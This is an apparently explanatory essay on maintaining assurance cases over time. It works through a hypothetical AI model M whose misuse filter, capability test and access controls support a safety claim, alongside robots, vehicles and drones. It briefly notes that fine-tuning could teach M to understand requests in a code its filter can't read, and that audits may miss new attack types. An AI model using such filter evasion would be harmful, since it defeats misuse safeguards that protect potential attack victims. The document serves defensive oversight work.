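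If the penalty moves a share of belief equal to the window's disbelief, and we leave out the uncertainty added by hand, one violation in ten frames would cut belief in the cone detector from 0.956 to 0.876. Each window without a violation would raise it by about 0.0002, so recovery would take more than 440 of them. The penalty is hardest to undo when the claim had a lot of evidence behind it, which seems backwards.

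In the simulations, belief fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because some were hiding others, and then recovered slowly. A drive without violations strengthened belief, and a short drive at night left some uncertainty because it produced little data. These results show that the rule does what its designers wanted, but not that 0.88 is the right amount of belief after one bad frame.

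For M, the natural unit is a whole audit, which passes or fails at the 1% limit. Counting individual requests would penalise the filter for 4 misses a week, which the claim allows. Here is how the rules respond to the twenty-first audit:

| Rule | After 20 good audits | After the audit with 18 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Claim stands | Claim defeated |
| Bayesian counting of requests | Estimated miss rate 0.40% | Estimated miss rate 0.47% |
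| Subjective logic, one audit per window | Belief 0.91, disbelief 0, uncertainty 0.09 | Belief 0.58, disbelief 0.33, uncertainty 0.09 |

Subjective logic gives the most sensible immediate answer of the three. But belief would need 84 good audits, over more than a year and a half, to return to 0.91, even if the developer repaired the filter the next day. A repaired filter is in effect a new one, so the developer should probably start new counts from the date of the repair.

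### How quickly old audits should fade

Bayesian counting works much better if older data count for less. A window ignores everything before a certain date. Discounting reduces the weight of old data gradually. Every week, the program multiplies all earlier counts by a factor below 1 and then adds the counts from the new audit. With a factor of 0.8, last week's audit keeps 80% of its weight, and one from ten weeks ago keeps about 11%.

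Forgetting older requests leaves fewer to estimate from, so the estimate varies more by chance. This hardly matters while M's true miss rate is 0.4%, because even a one-week window then very rarely gives a false alarm. The last column of the table therefore assumes a filter whose miss rate stays at 0.8%, which is within the limit but close to it.

| Data used | Estimate after the audit with 18 misses | Bad week in which the estimate passes 1% | Chance of a false alarm in any week at a true rate of 0.8% |
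|---|---|---|---|
| All audits, equal weight | 0.47% | 16th | Under 0.1% |
| Discounted by 0.8 a week | 0.68% | 3rd | About 2% |
| Last four weeks | 0.75% | 2nd | About 7% |
| Discounted by 0.5 a week | 1.10% | 1st | About 11% |
| Latest week | 1.80% | 1st | About 18% |

With the filter so close to its limit, using only the latest week would cause nine or ten false alarms a year. A factor of 0.8 would cause about one, but the developer would notice the change two weeks later. M's filter normally stays well below 1%, so its developer can use the latest week alone. A developer with a smaller margin would do better to audit more requests than to lengthen the window.

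Another option is to keep all the data but test each week for a break. *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026), which is about physical systems with several stable states, compares two explanations of the newest counts: either they fit the accumulated history, or the history no longer applies and the estimate should restart from a weak prior. For M, a week with 4 misses fits the history far better. A week with 18 is over 4,000 times as probable under a fresh start. The fresh start becomes the better explanation at 11 misses, which happens to be the first count above the 1% limit. The method also discounts old data, but if it does so too quickly, according to the paper, "every small change looks like a crisis".

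Discounting is useful in subjective logic too. Herd and Heinemann suggest using it to increase uncertainty when no fresh evidence arrives, but they don't work out the details. If M's developer multiplied its count of good audits by 0.9 every week, the count would level off at 10, so belief could never rise above 0.83, however long the good run lasted. If the audits then stopped for ten weeks, belief would fall from 0.83 to about 0.64 and uncertainty would rise to 0.36, but disbelief would stay at zero. This is the correct result, because the claim would have lost support but nothing would have counted against it.

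### When observations depend on one another

All these calculations assume that the observations are independent. Consecutive camera frames aren't, because a cone hidden behind another cone stays hidden for a while. Herd and Heinemann assume that their windows are independent and leave the problem to later work.

M's audit could have the same weakness. Bad luck is an implausible explanation for the 18 misses only if the requests are independent. Suppose the true miss rate is still 0.4% but misses come in batches of nine nearly identical requests. The weekly counts would then jump between 0, 9 and 18, and about 7% of audits would show at least 18 misses even if the filter hadn't changed. The developer could reduce this problem by grouping similar requests and counting each group once.

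Good results can also mislead when tests are not independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines confidence in the claim that software fails at most once in 10,000 demands, a target from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. If the software passes every test, an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent becomes steadily more confident in the claim. If the assessor instead allows a 5% chance that successes cluster together, the most cautious estimate of confidence rises at first, peaks, and then falls towards zero as the software passes more tests.

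More successes can reduce confidence in a claim, because a very long clean run may mean that the tests are too easy or that whatever checks the results can't recognise a failure. M's audit would look just as clean if reviewers didn't recognise a new kind of attack request.

Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies and the method calculates the lowest confidence compatible with them. Their result covers only testing without failures and a constant failure rate, so it would not suit a filter that changes every few weeks. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), extends the analysis to tests with failures. It finds that the effect of assuming independence ranges from negligible to far too large.

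### Choosing priors and thresholds

Someone also has to choose the prior, and the choice can matter a lot. Salako and Zhao give three priors that all have an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Before any testing, these priors give 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that. In the runway example, the prior came from 32 tests. If the same success rate had come from 320 tests, 4 failures in 10 runs would have lowered the estimate only to 0.745.

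Conservative inference also partly addresses this objection. In its usual form, it requires only a statement from the assessor, such as "90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000". The calculation then uses the worst prior that fits the statement, so the result is pessimistic. Denney and Pai's risk ratio is another partial solution, because comparing a risk with its approved level requires less trust in tiny absolute probabilities. For M, the filter lets through 4.5 times as many prohibited requests at 1.8% as at 0.4%.

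Thresholds are just as arbitrary. Denney and Pai calculate theirs from the spread of the prior, which at least shows how they chose them. Diemert observes that there is no established way to decide how much confidence is enough to keep operating a system, or whether a rise from 0.87 to 0.89 is meaningful.

Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to prevent overreaction. Checking whether it persists takes very little time in a car that produces many frames a second, but M's developer would have to wait another week for the next audit. The developer should therefore run an extra audit immediately.

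### Can a whole argument have a number?

M's top claim needs all three supports, A, B and C, so the developer has to combine its confidence in them. Suppose it is 95% confident in A and 98% confident in C. For B, it adds half the uncertainty to the belief, as subjective logic normally does to get a single probability. This gives a probability for B of 95% before the bad audit and 62% after it.

| Way of combining the supports | Top claim before | Top claim after |
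|---|---|---|
| Multiply the confidences | 88% | 58% |
| Add up the doubts and subtract from 100% | 88% | 55% |
| Take the average | 96% | 85% |

Multiplying the confidence levels of the supports is valid if the supports are independent. Adding the doubts about each support and subtracting the total from 1 gives a lower limit on confidence, whether or not the supports are independent. Averaging is wrong for M because two strong supports can keep the average high even when a third, which the argument needs, has failed.

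Several published methods have this flaw or a similar one. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve techniques for NASA. They found implausible results for nine and had no suitable worked example to test for the other three.

One of their examples has 21 hazards. Undermining the evidence about one hazard lowered the calculated support for the safety claim only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they then treated 19 of the well-covered hazards as one, support fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence were the same. With another technique, switching from almost complete trust in the list of hazards to almost none reduced confidence in safety from 90% to 86%.

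Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that any of the techniques work. The best was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They put the burden of proof on the people proposing a technique, and suggest checking whether different assessors get similar numbers and whether low confidence goes with more accidents.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the most direct answer. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after the argument has passed a logical check and its authors have dealt with every challenge. An argument with one badly undermined support would fail the logical check, so its strong supports could not produce a misleadingly high confidence figure. They used to multiply confidences or add up doubts throughout an argument, but now do so only in special cases, because confidence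 in the top claim always came out very low. Their new formulas depend on why a claim has several supports. For example, each support may cover a different part of the problem, or the supports may offer independent reasons for the same conclusion.

Bloomfield and Rushby dismiss the example about merging hazards as contrived because smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence. This argument is convincing for a test campaign split into ten parts, but it relies on assessors to adjust their numbers correctly. Avoiding the counterexamples also falls short of Graydon and Holloway's standard, which requires data on real assessors and real accidents.

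The reply helps less once a system is in use. Bloomfield and Rushby object to subjective logic partly because it mixes evidence against a claim into the assessment of its strength. They want any problem raised by such evidence resolved before that assessment. After M's bad audit, their method would give no confidence figure until the developer had dealt with the 18 misses, which is effectively the yes-or-no rule.

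The critique applies less to Denney and Pai's method, because most of its numbers are rates of countable events. Counting events can't check a belief of 0.58 in a claim. Diemert warns that readers confuse such beliefs with event rates, and may take 96% confidence in a claim to mean that the system will fail 4 times in 100.

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) classify each claim as true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. A claim is true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise it is uncertain. If the justification for a step in the argument fails, the claim above it becomes uncertain. This is the right result for M when the test behind claim A expires. But when a claim needs several supports and one is false, the claim becomes false too. One bad audit would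 therefore make M's top claim false, even though the risk might still be acceptably low. The researchers have not yet tried the method on a real safety case.

Diemert's alternative, a language called Certus, lets an author express confidence in phrases such as "very high belief" and attach them to indicators. M's developer could write that belief in the filter claim is high while the latest miss rate is at most 1%, and low otherwise. With only two levels, this is hardly more informative than a yes-or-no rule, but the author can add more levels, and readers are unlikely to mistake "low belief" for a measured failure rate.

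## How is expired evidence found and the argument repaired?

Nobody will be alerted when the attack-task test expires on 28 August unless someone has arranged an alert. The expiry gives the developer no new information about M, whereas the audit does when M's filter performs badly for a week. Software can find evidence that is too old or that describes an earlier version, and list the claims that rest on it. But it can't easily recognise that a better testing method has made an old result misleading, and most repairs still need a person.

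### The maintenance cycle

*Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reviewed methods for keeping safety cases up to date. It found that safety standards recommend a process but give no specific guidelines, and that engineers in industry still did the work by hand, which was expensive and error-prone.

For M's expired test, the full cycle would look like this:

1. A program or a person notices that the March result has passed its end date.
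2. Someone traces the claims that rest on it. These are GA, the claim about M's present ability, and G0, the top claim, but not GA1, which is only about March.
3. Someone decides which of these claims have really lost support, since a claim may have other evidence.
4. The developer repeats the test, finds other evidence or narrows the claim.
5. Someone accepts the repair and records the reasons.

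Kelly and McDermid warn that when engineers trace a change through a safety argument informally, nobody can guarantee even a basic level of repeatability. Two engineers might trace the same change and list different effects.

### Clocks, version links and human judgement

Elapsed time is the easiest cause of expiry to catch, because a program only has to compare two dates. The program should send a reminder well before the end date. If repeating M's attack-task test takes three weeks, the developer has to start by 7 August to avoid a gap in the evidence.

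To catch a system change, the developer needs to link each evidence item to the version it describes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* calls for timestamps and automated traceability to earlier versions. It lists new tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks) as relevant changes, along with retraining, so recording the version of M's weights would not be enough. That record would also miss the opening of fine-tuning, which doesn't alter the developer's own copy of M.

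Version links can also flag evidence as expired too often. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its model every 24 hours, so a strict link would invalidate the test every day. *A Structured Approach* includes an argument that takes less work, which compares the new version with the previous one. But if each update is allowed to raise M's score by half a percentage point, ten updates could raise it by five points. To catch this accumulated increase, M's developer should compare every version with the one it tested in March.

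New knowledge is harder to notice because nothing in M's files changes. Suppose that in June researchers publish a better way of getting models to solve attack tasks. Someone has to read their work, realise that it applies to M and mark the March result as doubtful. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats this as a separate job from monitoring the system. The people responsible collect new regulations, reports of failures and feedback from operators, and the assurance plan specifies when and how they do it.

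Once somebody has recognised the problem, a program can list all the results now in doubt, including those for other models, if the developer has linked every test report to the testing method as well as the version.

### Checking an argument against engineering files

*Checkable Safety Cases*, by Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, proposes automated checks that a safety case is consistent with the other documents engineers produce. The safety case's author builds the argument from typed claims, which are recurring kinds of claim whose meaning is built into the software. Each typed claim has links to engineering models and a criterion for consistency with them. If an engineer deletes a safety goal or modifies a requirement, the software can find the claims that no longer match.

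For M, a typed claim might have the form "version V solves at most X% of the tasks in test T". The criterion would be that V is the version customers now use. When the developer released a new version, the check would fail and the software would mark the claim for rechecking. Cârlan developed the approach further in *Checkable Safety Arguments* (2024). OMG adapted the statuses in its SACM 2.4 draft from that work.

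CrESt, a German research project, applied checkable safety cases to platooning, in which vehicles drive close together under automatic control. Vehicles often join and leave a platoon, so engineers would struggle to reassess the safety case by hand each time.

These checks can only show that two records agree. M's argument could still pass them if the March tasks were too easy or a tester typed the wrong version number into the report.

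The records also tend to be in different tools. In *Towards the Co-evolution of Models, Code, and Assurance Cases*, Meijer, Mahadevan and colleagues present CAID, a framework that tracks dependencies across the tools for designs, code and arguments. M's developer would need something similar, because its test results, filter settings and customer permissions are probably in separate systems.

### Reuse, recheck or revise

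Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, define what should happen to an argument after a system changes. Their method gives each part of the argument one of three values:

- **reuse:** it still holds
- **recheck:** the analysis cannot determine whether it holds
- **revise:** it no longer holds

*Assuring Product Lines of Complex Systems* (Chechik, 2025) illustrates the method with a driver-assistance system. The top claim is that the driver immediately regains full control whenever the system raises an alarm. Each alarm has its own lower claim. An update removes the alarm for unknown lane markings and adds one for speed-limit violations.

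1. Working down from the top, the software searches the updated design for alarms. It drops the claim about the old alarm and finds that the new one has no claim. The step that divides the argument by alarm therefore needs revision.
2. Working up from the bottom, the software determines whether the evidence about the remaining alarms still applies. It can repeat a formal check or use a cheaper comparison of the old and new designs.
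3. Each higher claim takes the worst value among the claims below it and the step that connects them. The top claim needs revision until somebody adds a claim about the speed-limit alarm and supports it.

The worst-value rule works well for M. An expired test would set the top claim to "recheck", and making fine-tuning available would set it to "revise", but neither value implies that M is dangerous.

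The rest of the method needs a more formal argument than M's. Murphy and colleagues can analyse a step automatically only if its author built it from a formal template. They mark any other step, and everything beneath it, as "recheck". M's author wrote the top step by hand, so after any change to M the method would mark the whole argument for rechecking, including the claim about the filter. This would be an example of overly pessimistic impact analysis, which Abeywickrama and colleagues list among the known problems of safety case maintenance.

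The method doesn't cover new knowledge. Murphy and colleagues assume that a claim never loses its support if it doesn't refer to the system's design. One such claim is that the program doing a formal check is correct. The equivalent claim for M is that the testing method reveals a model's full ability, which a better method could show to be false.

The method was designed for families of products and can give a claim different values for different configurations. If M's developer opened fine-tuning to only some customers, the March result would still apply to the version everyone else uses. This would give the top claim little support, because people planning attacks would try to become customers with fine-tuning access.

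### Deciding what to test again first

A large change can put many claims in doubt at once. ReASSURE, a method that Murphy, Chechik and two co-authors published in 2025, helps engineers decide where to start. As Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it, engineers label evidence in advance with the cost of producing it again. After an update or a persistent alarm, they identify the affected parts of the argument and use these labels to set priorities. They also analyse components separately and combine the results, an approach called compositional analysis. This should save them from repeating work on components that the change didn't affect.

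Abeywickrama and colleagues report no results for ReASSURE, but they borrow from it in their continuous assurance framework of November 2025. In that framework, repair starts with a package of design changes, monitor logs, incident reports and reopened claims. Engineers classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. For each invalid or uncertain claim, they choose a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, and they rank the work by cost and importance to safety. When the new evidence arrives, they change the claim's label from "DeferredEvidence" to "EvidenceProvided" and increase its version number.

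Suppose M's test expires in the same week that fine-tuning opens. Checking what customers can do with M takes an hour, and repeating the attack-task test takes three weeks. The developer should do the quick check first, because it would show that customers can retrain M, so testing the developer's own version would no longer be enough. But the developer can't prioritize checks only by how long they take, or the three-week test might never be run.

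*Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) treats a similar choice as the problem of finding the cheapest set of evidence that supports the claims a software change requires. The method assumes it is already known which old evidence still applies, so it could help M's developer plan a retest but not discover that M needs one.

Abeywickrama and colleagues use a nuclear robot as an example for the continuous assurance framework. A formal check of the robot's safety controller covered 209 states and showed that the controller's behaviour was deterministic and that it could never reach a state with no way forward. The check gives useful results about the robot but doesn't test the repair process. Automated impact analysis and selective replacement of evidence are still future work.

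### What could justify a lifetime of 180 days?

A fixed lifetime guards against developments that nobody notices, so its proper length depends on how often these occur. Suppose that a development serious enough to overturn M's test result appears once every two years (730 days) on average, at random times. The chance of at least one within t days is:

```
1 − e^(−t/730)
```

For 180 days, the chance is about 22%. To keep it below 5%, the developer would have to repeat the test every 37 days.

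If the developer's staff follow the research closely and promptly catch four out of five such developments, they will miss one about once in ten years, and the chance of missing one within 180 days is about 5%. A lifetime of 180 days might therefore be reasonable for a developer that monitors the research this closely, but it is far too long for one that relies on expiry dates alone.

Both rates would be hard to estimate. The developer could start by retesting old models with current methods to see how often the results change enough to matter. For each such change, it could check whether its staff had noticed the cause before the retest. The past may still be a poor guide if attack methods start to improve faster. Until it has some data, the developer would do better to choose a short lifetime and extend it with experience.

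### Support A after 28 August

Suppose that M's developer has no new test result by 29 August, and that the filter and access claims are in good order. The developer could treat the expired result in any of these ways:

| Policy | Claim about M's ability | Top claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeated | Defeated | Defeated | A late test looks as serious as a dangerous discovery |
| Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | The developer may leave it that way indefinitely |
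| Valid with reduced confidence | Confidence falls from 95% to 90% | Confidence falls from 88% to 84% | Nobody has to act on any particular date |

The percentages start from the earlier figures of 95% confidence in A, 95% in B and 98% in C, which multiply to 88%. They also include the 5% chance that an unnoticed development has overturned the March result. If the developer did nothing for another 180 days, confidence in the top claim would still be 80%. This gradual decline may be realistic, but it makes the expiry date almost meaningless.

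Treating the claim as defeated is the most cautious policy, and it makes sense where stopping the system causes little disruption. For M, it could mean cutting off every customer because a test was a day late. A developer facing that prospect would have a strong incentive to give its tests very long lifetimes.

"Undetermined" is the best description, since the developer no longer has current evidence either way. But that status needs a deadline and interim restrictions. For example, the developer could let M keep running for 30 days without new tools or wider access. If there were no result by 28 September, the developer would treat the top claim as defeated and suspend the service.

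Suppose the new test finishes on 18 September and M solves 7% of the tasks. A reviewer confirms that the tasks are the same and the testing methods are at least as strong as in March. The ability claim is supported again, and the new result is valid until 17 March 2027.

If M instead solves 13%, the ability claim is false and the top claim is defeated. If M itself hasn't changed, the March test most likely underestimated its ability. The developer should then recheck every other result it obtained with the March method, even those that have not expired.

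### Automatic repair and human review

Automatic repair is most practical when a program can produce the new evidence and the argument keeps the same structure. ICSA's *Architecting Trustworthy Self-adaptive Systems* (2019), a proposal for a conference tutorial, presents ENTRUST, a method for software that reconfigures itself while running. Each new configuration comes with a new version of the assurance case. ENTRUST's developers tried it on prototype software for ocean monitoring and online finance.

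Updating the nuclear robot's argument is also partly automatic. When an engineer saves the list of properties to check, a plugin runs the checks and updates the argument with the results. But the plugin monitors only that list, so if an engineer edits only the robot's model, an outdated result might remain in the argument. Some checks return a number, such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone, and a person still has to decide whether the new number is acceptable.

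Repairing the reasoning itself is harder, and both Murphy and colleagues and Chechik leave it to future work. A program designed only to restore consistency could repair M's argument in the wrong way. If the retest gave 13%, the program could change the claim to "M solves at most 15% of the tasks", which would match the evidence without making M any safer.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that AI systems may change too quickly for people to maintain assurance cases by hand, and recommends that these cases track the events that invalidate them. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest automating repairs to low-impact claims and keeping people involved when the stakes are high.

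A sensible rule for M would be to let software withdraw support from a claim immediately but require a person to restore it. Restoring support by mistake could leave a dangerous service running, which is worse than losing some staff time and perhaps some business to a mistaken withdrawal. The developer could make an exception for routine evidence, such as a weekly audit that passes all its checks.

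Whoever restores the claim should record their name, the date, the version of M, the new evidence and their reasons for accepting it. The labels in the continuous assurance framework have no place for the approver's name. The developer should also record who allowed M to keep running after 28 August, because an investigator would want to know this if someone used M in an attack before the retest finished.

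## How can an argument be valid only while certain conditions hold?

The argument for M depends on customers being unable to fine-tune it. The developer can record this as an assumption, which nobody checks after approval, or as a validity condition, a statement that a monitor tests while M is in use. When customers gain access to fine-tuning, the assumption will look unchanged in the diagram, but the validity condition will fail, which the developer can plan for.

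GSN has a symbol for assumptions, and SACM's AssertedContext can make one claim a precondition of another, but neither standard provides a way to check whether these conditions hold. One option, shown in slides from the Software Certification Consortium (2023), is to write a test on the GSN solution itself. For example, `%x% != null for 3` is true if a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps.

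Some assumptions can't become conditions. No program can check every morning whether M's attack tasks resemble real attacks, so people have to review that assumption from time to time. Access settings are much easier to check because a program can read them.

### Certificates with conditions attached

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) for machines that first connect to each other in use. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2015) uses the example of a tractor and a baler, which rolls cut crops into bales and can control the tractor's speed and steering. Different companies make the two machines, and there are far too many possible pairs to analyse them all, so products on the market at the time worked only in pairs that the manufacturers had already analysed.

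A ConSert has three kinds of element:

- **Guarantee:** a safety property that the machine offers to others
- **Demand:** a safety property that it needs from others
- **Runtime evidence:** any check during operation that returns true or false, such as whether the temperature is within a certain range

Each guarantee has a formula that combines demands and runtime evidence using AND and OR. Safety experts or an independent body check the argument behind the formulas by hand before they issue the certificate. The machines themselves then exchange guarantees and evaluate the formulas.

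A certificate can offer several guarantees, ranked from best to worst. The baler's best guarantee allows full automation anywhere. The next allows it only in certain areas, such as fields away from housing, where fewer people are likely to be nearby. The last allows only very limited operation, without automated steering or acceleration from a standstill. This last guarantee has no conditions, so the baler always has a safe mode to fall back on. The middle guarantee relies on GPS and a map to determine where the tractor is. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that this location check would have to be safe, and assume for their example that it is.

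### A robot with two speeds

*Overture*, an introduction to ConSerts from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a robot arm that shares a workbench with people. The arm has one guarantee for full speed and another for reduced speed. A faster arm takes longer to stop, so it needs more warning before anyone can reach it. A laser scanner provides this warning by checking that a zone around the robot is empty. The size of the zone is calculated by assuming that people approach at 1.6 metres per second.

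The distances and times below are invented. The distances do not include the space needed to allow for the scanner's reaction time.

| Guarantee | Warning the robot needs | Empty zone | Warning after 0.1 s of network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1.0 s | 2 m | 1.15 s |
| Reduced speed | 0.5 s | 1 m | 0.525 s |

Combining the certificates for the robot, its workspace and the scanner gives these formulas:

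```
FullSpeed    = Zone2mEmpty AND ModesConfigured AND InstallationApproved
ReducedSpeed = Zone1mEmpty AND ModesConfigured AND InstallationApproved
```

A health and safety engineer checks the last two items by hand. If somebody steps within 2 metres, the full-speed guarantee lapses but the reduced-speed guarantee still holds, so the robot slows down. If they come within 1 metre, it stops.

Software checks the certificates at two stages. When an engineer assembles the system, a composition check determines whether the demands and guarantees are compatible at all. It would reject a scanner that could never give this robot more than 0.3 seconds of warning. While the robot works, a monitor checks which guarantees currently hold.

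The monitor treats an unknown value as false, so a scanner that has sent no data can't support either guarantee. This is safer than the range check Wei and colleagues used for their underwater vehicle, because that check passed even if no data had arrived. The monitor also takes a majority vote over recent readings, so one faulty reading won't stop the robot. But with a window of three readings, a real change has to show up in two of them before the monitor reacts.

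Fraunhofer IESE derives the formulas from a GSN argument. Top-level goals become guarantees, solutions that rely on another system become demands, and solutions available only during operation become runtime evidence. "Argument over all" becomes AND, and "argument over at least one" becomes OR. Unlike a finished GSN diagram, the formula therefore shows whether a claim still holds if one of its supports is lost.

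### Passing on the whole argument

A ConSert contains the conclusions of a safety argument and the conditions under which they hold, but not the argument. A digital dependability identity (DDI) would also contain the argument, along with the requirements, the evidence and models of how failures spread. "Dependability" covers properties such as reliability as well as safety. The manufacturer would issue the DDI with the component and maintain it for as long as the component exists.

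Schneider and colleagues also wanted a common exchange format, semi-automated analysis of the effects of design changes, and a central registry. A manufacturer could use the registry to check whether a new machine would work safely with those already in use. Similarly, a company that builds a product on top of M might have a safety case that depends on M's filter, and it could learn from an up-to-date DDI when the claim about the filter lapsed.

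Schneider and colleagues called ConSerts an "embryonic" version of digital dependability identities (DDIs), and Fraunhofer IESE still describes the two as not fully integrated. SESAME, a European project on teams of robots, developed DDIs that software can execute. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, these contain models of hazards and their causes, effects and possible corrective actions. Aslansefat and colleagues (2022) built SafeDrones, a prototype that assesses a drone's reliability and risk while it operates.

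### Completing the argument at runtime

With ConSerts, experts approve every guarantee in advance and the software chooses among them. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes ENTRUST, which instead produces new evidence during operation. ENTRUST starts from a GSN pattern with placeholders. Before deployment, engineers fill in whatever doesn't depend on the configuration, such as evidence that the control software can't get stuck. The controller fills in the rest each time it reconfigures the system.

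The top claim in the pattern is that the system always meets its requirements. It has two supports: the current configuration meets them, and if something changes, the controller will move to another configuration that does.

The main example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the ocean, such as its temperature. The controller can switch each sensor on or off and change the vehicle's speed. There are three requirements for the configuration:

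- **R1:** take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled.
- **R2:** use at most 120 joules of sensor energy over the same distance.
- **R3:** if several configurations meet R1 and R2, use one with the lowest cost. In the example, the cost is the sensor energy in joules plus 200 divided by the speed.

A fourth, failsafe requirement is for the vehicle to stop if the controller hasn't found a suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate. Engineers can verify before deployment that the controller meets this requirement, because compliance doesn't depend on what the sensors are doing.

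Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, and sensor 3 drops from four measurements a second to one. With no reconfiguration, the vehicle would take only 13 of the 20 measurements it needs. The controller responds as follows:

1. It enters the new rate into a mathematical model of the sensors.
2. It calculates the results for 147 configurations, made up of 7 sensor combinations at 21 speeds.
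3. It discards those that fail R1 or R2 and selects the cheapest of the rest, which is sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.
4. It switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off and then changes the speed.
5. It adds the new configuration and the calculated results to the argument, and stores that version.

Auditors can use the stored versions to see how the argument justified any past configuration. In a supervised system, an operator can also read the new version before approving a major change.

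Calinescu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle whose sensors degraded and recovered, and on a prototype currency trading system with 64 configurations. The controller made the right choice in every scenario, and also in 30 trials each for vehicles with three, four, five and six sensors, with randomly chosen costs and energy use. After a change, checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the three-sensor vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system.

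The time needed grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Six sensors and the same 21 speeds would give 1,323 configurations. Even at 10 milliseconds each, roughly the rate for the three-sensor vehicle, checking them all would take about 13 seconds, and the vehicle would have to stop long before that. Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations and suggest faster methods for larger systems.

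The tests give good evidence that the controller works, but much less evidence that the resulting arguments would satisfy a regulator. Calinescu and colleagues assessed their own arguments, and assumed that the requirements were right and that the vehicle obeyed its controller. The evidence also depends on the model of the sensors. In this example, the controller reacts only to changes in how often a sensor takes measurements. If a sensor became less accurate but kept its usual rate, the controller would not recalculate, and the argument would still show R1 as met.

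### When a condition weakens gradually

*A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone* (Ryan Conmy, Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Stefanakos et al., 2024) presents a framework for a drone that users can configure in many ways. The framework reassesses risk during operation, partly because planning for the worst case can leave much of a system's capacity unused. It continually updates measures of confidence and connects them to the safety case through challenges. For example, a monitor tracks the battery's charge, and a challenge in the argument records what a shortfall in confidence means and which claims it affects.

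A ConSert would need a battery cut-off, perhaps 30% charge, below which the guarantee no longer held. Confidence that declines gradually can give an operator earlier warning, but someone still has to decide how low it can go before the drone must land. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting the safety case to the software that operators already use to monitor remote vehicles, so that they could re-evaluate the safety case's justifications against the vehicle's current situation.

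### Opening fine-tuning on Model M

Here is M's argument written as a ConSert. Support C has become conditions, and there are two weaker guarantees to fall back on.

```
CONDITIONS
TestCurrent    The original M has a current attack-task test
FilterOK       The latest audit found at most 1% misses
               for every version in use
NoPublicCopy   Nobody has published M's weights
NoTuning       Customers cannot fine-tune M, and
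               no fine-tuned version exists
OnlyTested     Every version in use has passed
               a current attack-task test

GUARANTEES, BEST FIRST
1  "M's cyber-misuse risk is acceptably low"
   = TestCurrent AND FilterOK AND NoPublicCopy AND NoTuning
2  "The risk is acceptably low while customers
   can use only tested versions of M"
   = FilterOK AND NoPublicCopy AND OnlyTested
3  "The developer's service adds no new misuse risk
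   while it is suspended"
   = always available
```

FilterOK has to cover every version because a customer might train M to understand requests in a code that the filter can't read.

When the developer opens fine-tuning, NoTuning becomes false and guarantee 1 lapses. What happens next depends on whether the developer has prepared for it.

| Situation | Best guarantee left | Action |
|---|---|---|
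| Software blocks each fine-tuned version until it passes the test | 2 | Keep offering the original M, and test the new versions |
| Customers can use fine-tuned versions immediately | 3 | Suspend M until the untested versions are blocked |

Guarantee 2 is available on the first day because the March test still applies to the original M. The developer still needs evidence that the block works. For example, a monitor could send a request to every untested version each hour and raise an alarm if it got an answer.

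The developer controls the fine-tuning setting, whereas the robot's designers can't prevent someone from walking towards the arm. The developer can therefore run the equivalent of a composition check before changing the setting. If the planned setting would make NoTuning false and there was no working block, the software could refuse the change before any customer got access.

In an ENTRUST version of the argument, each configuration would combine M's access settings with one version of the model and one of the filter. Before release, the developer would show that its controller can always suspend the service. For each configuration, the controller would then have to supply evidence that M stays within the 10% limit on attack tasks and that the filter stays within the 1% limit on misses.

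The method fits M poorly because the controller can't produce that evidence in time. The underwater vehicle's controller calculates the effect of a new configuration from a model of its sensors. M's developer has no such model for predicting how a fine-tuned version will perform on attack tasks, and the real test takes three weeks. The placeholder would stay empty, so the controller would have to suspend M. The developer could avoid this by testing a short list of configurations in advance, but the result would be much like a ConSert.

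### Conditions that cannot be restored

The developer can close fine-tuning again within minutes. But that doesn't remove the versions that customers have already trained, so NoTuning also requires that none exist. Guarantee 1 should return only after the developer has deleted them and a person has confirmed the deletion.

Published weights can't be recalled, so the condition NoPublicCopy needs to latch, meaning that once it has become false it stays false. Suppose a monitor searches file-sharing sites and finds M's weights on one of them. If the site deletes the file, the next search will find nothing, and a simple monitor would wrongly set NoPublicCopy back to true.

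Guarantee 3 helps little here because it covers only the developer's own service. Suspending M would cut off ordinary customers, but attackers could still run their copies without the filter. Whether the overall risk is still acceptable would depend on what M can do for someone who has retrained it, which the March test didn't measure. The developer would need a new argument, and in the meantime could warn the organisations most likely to be attacked.

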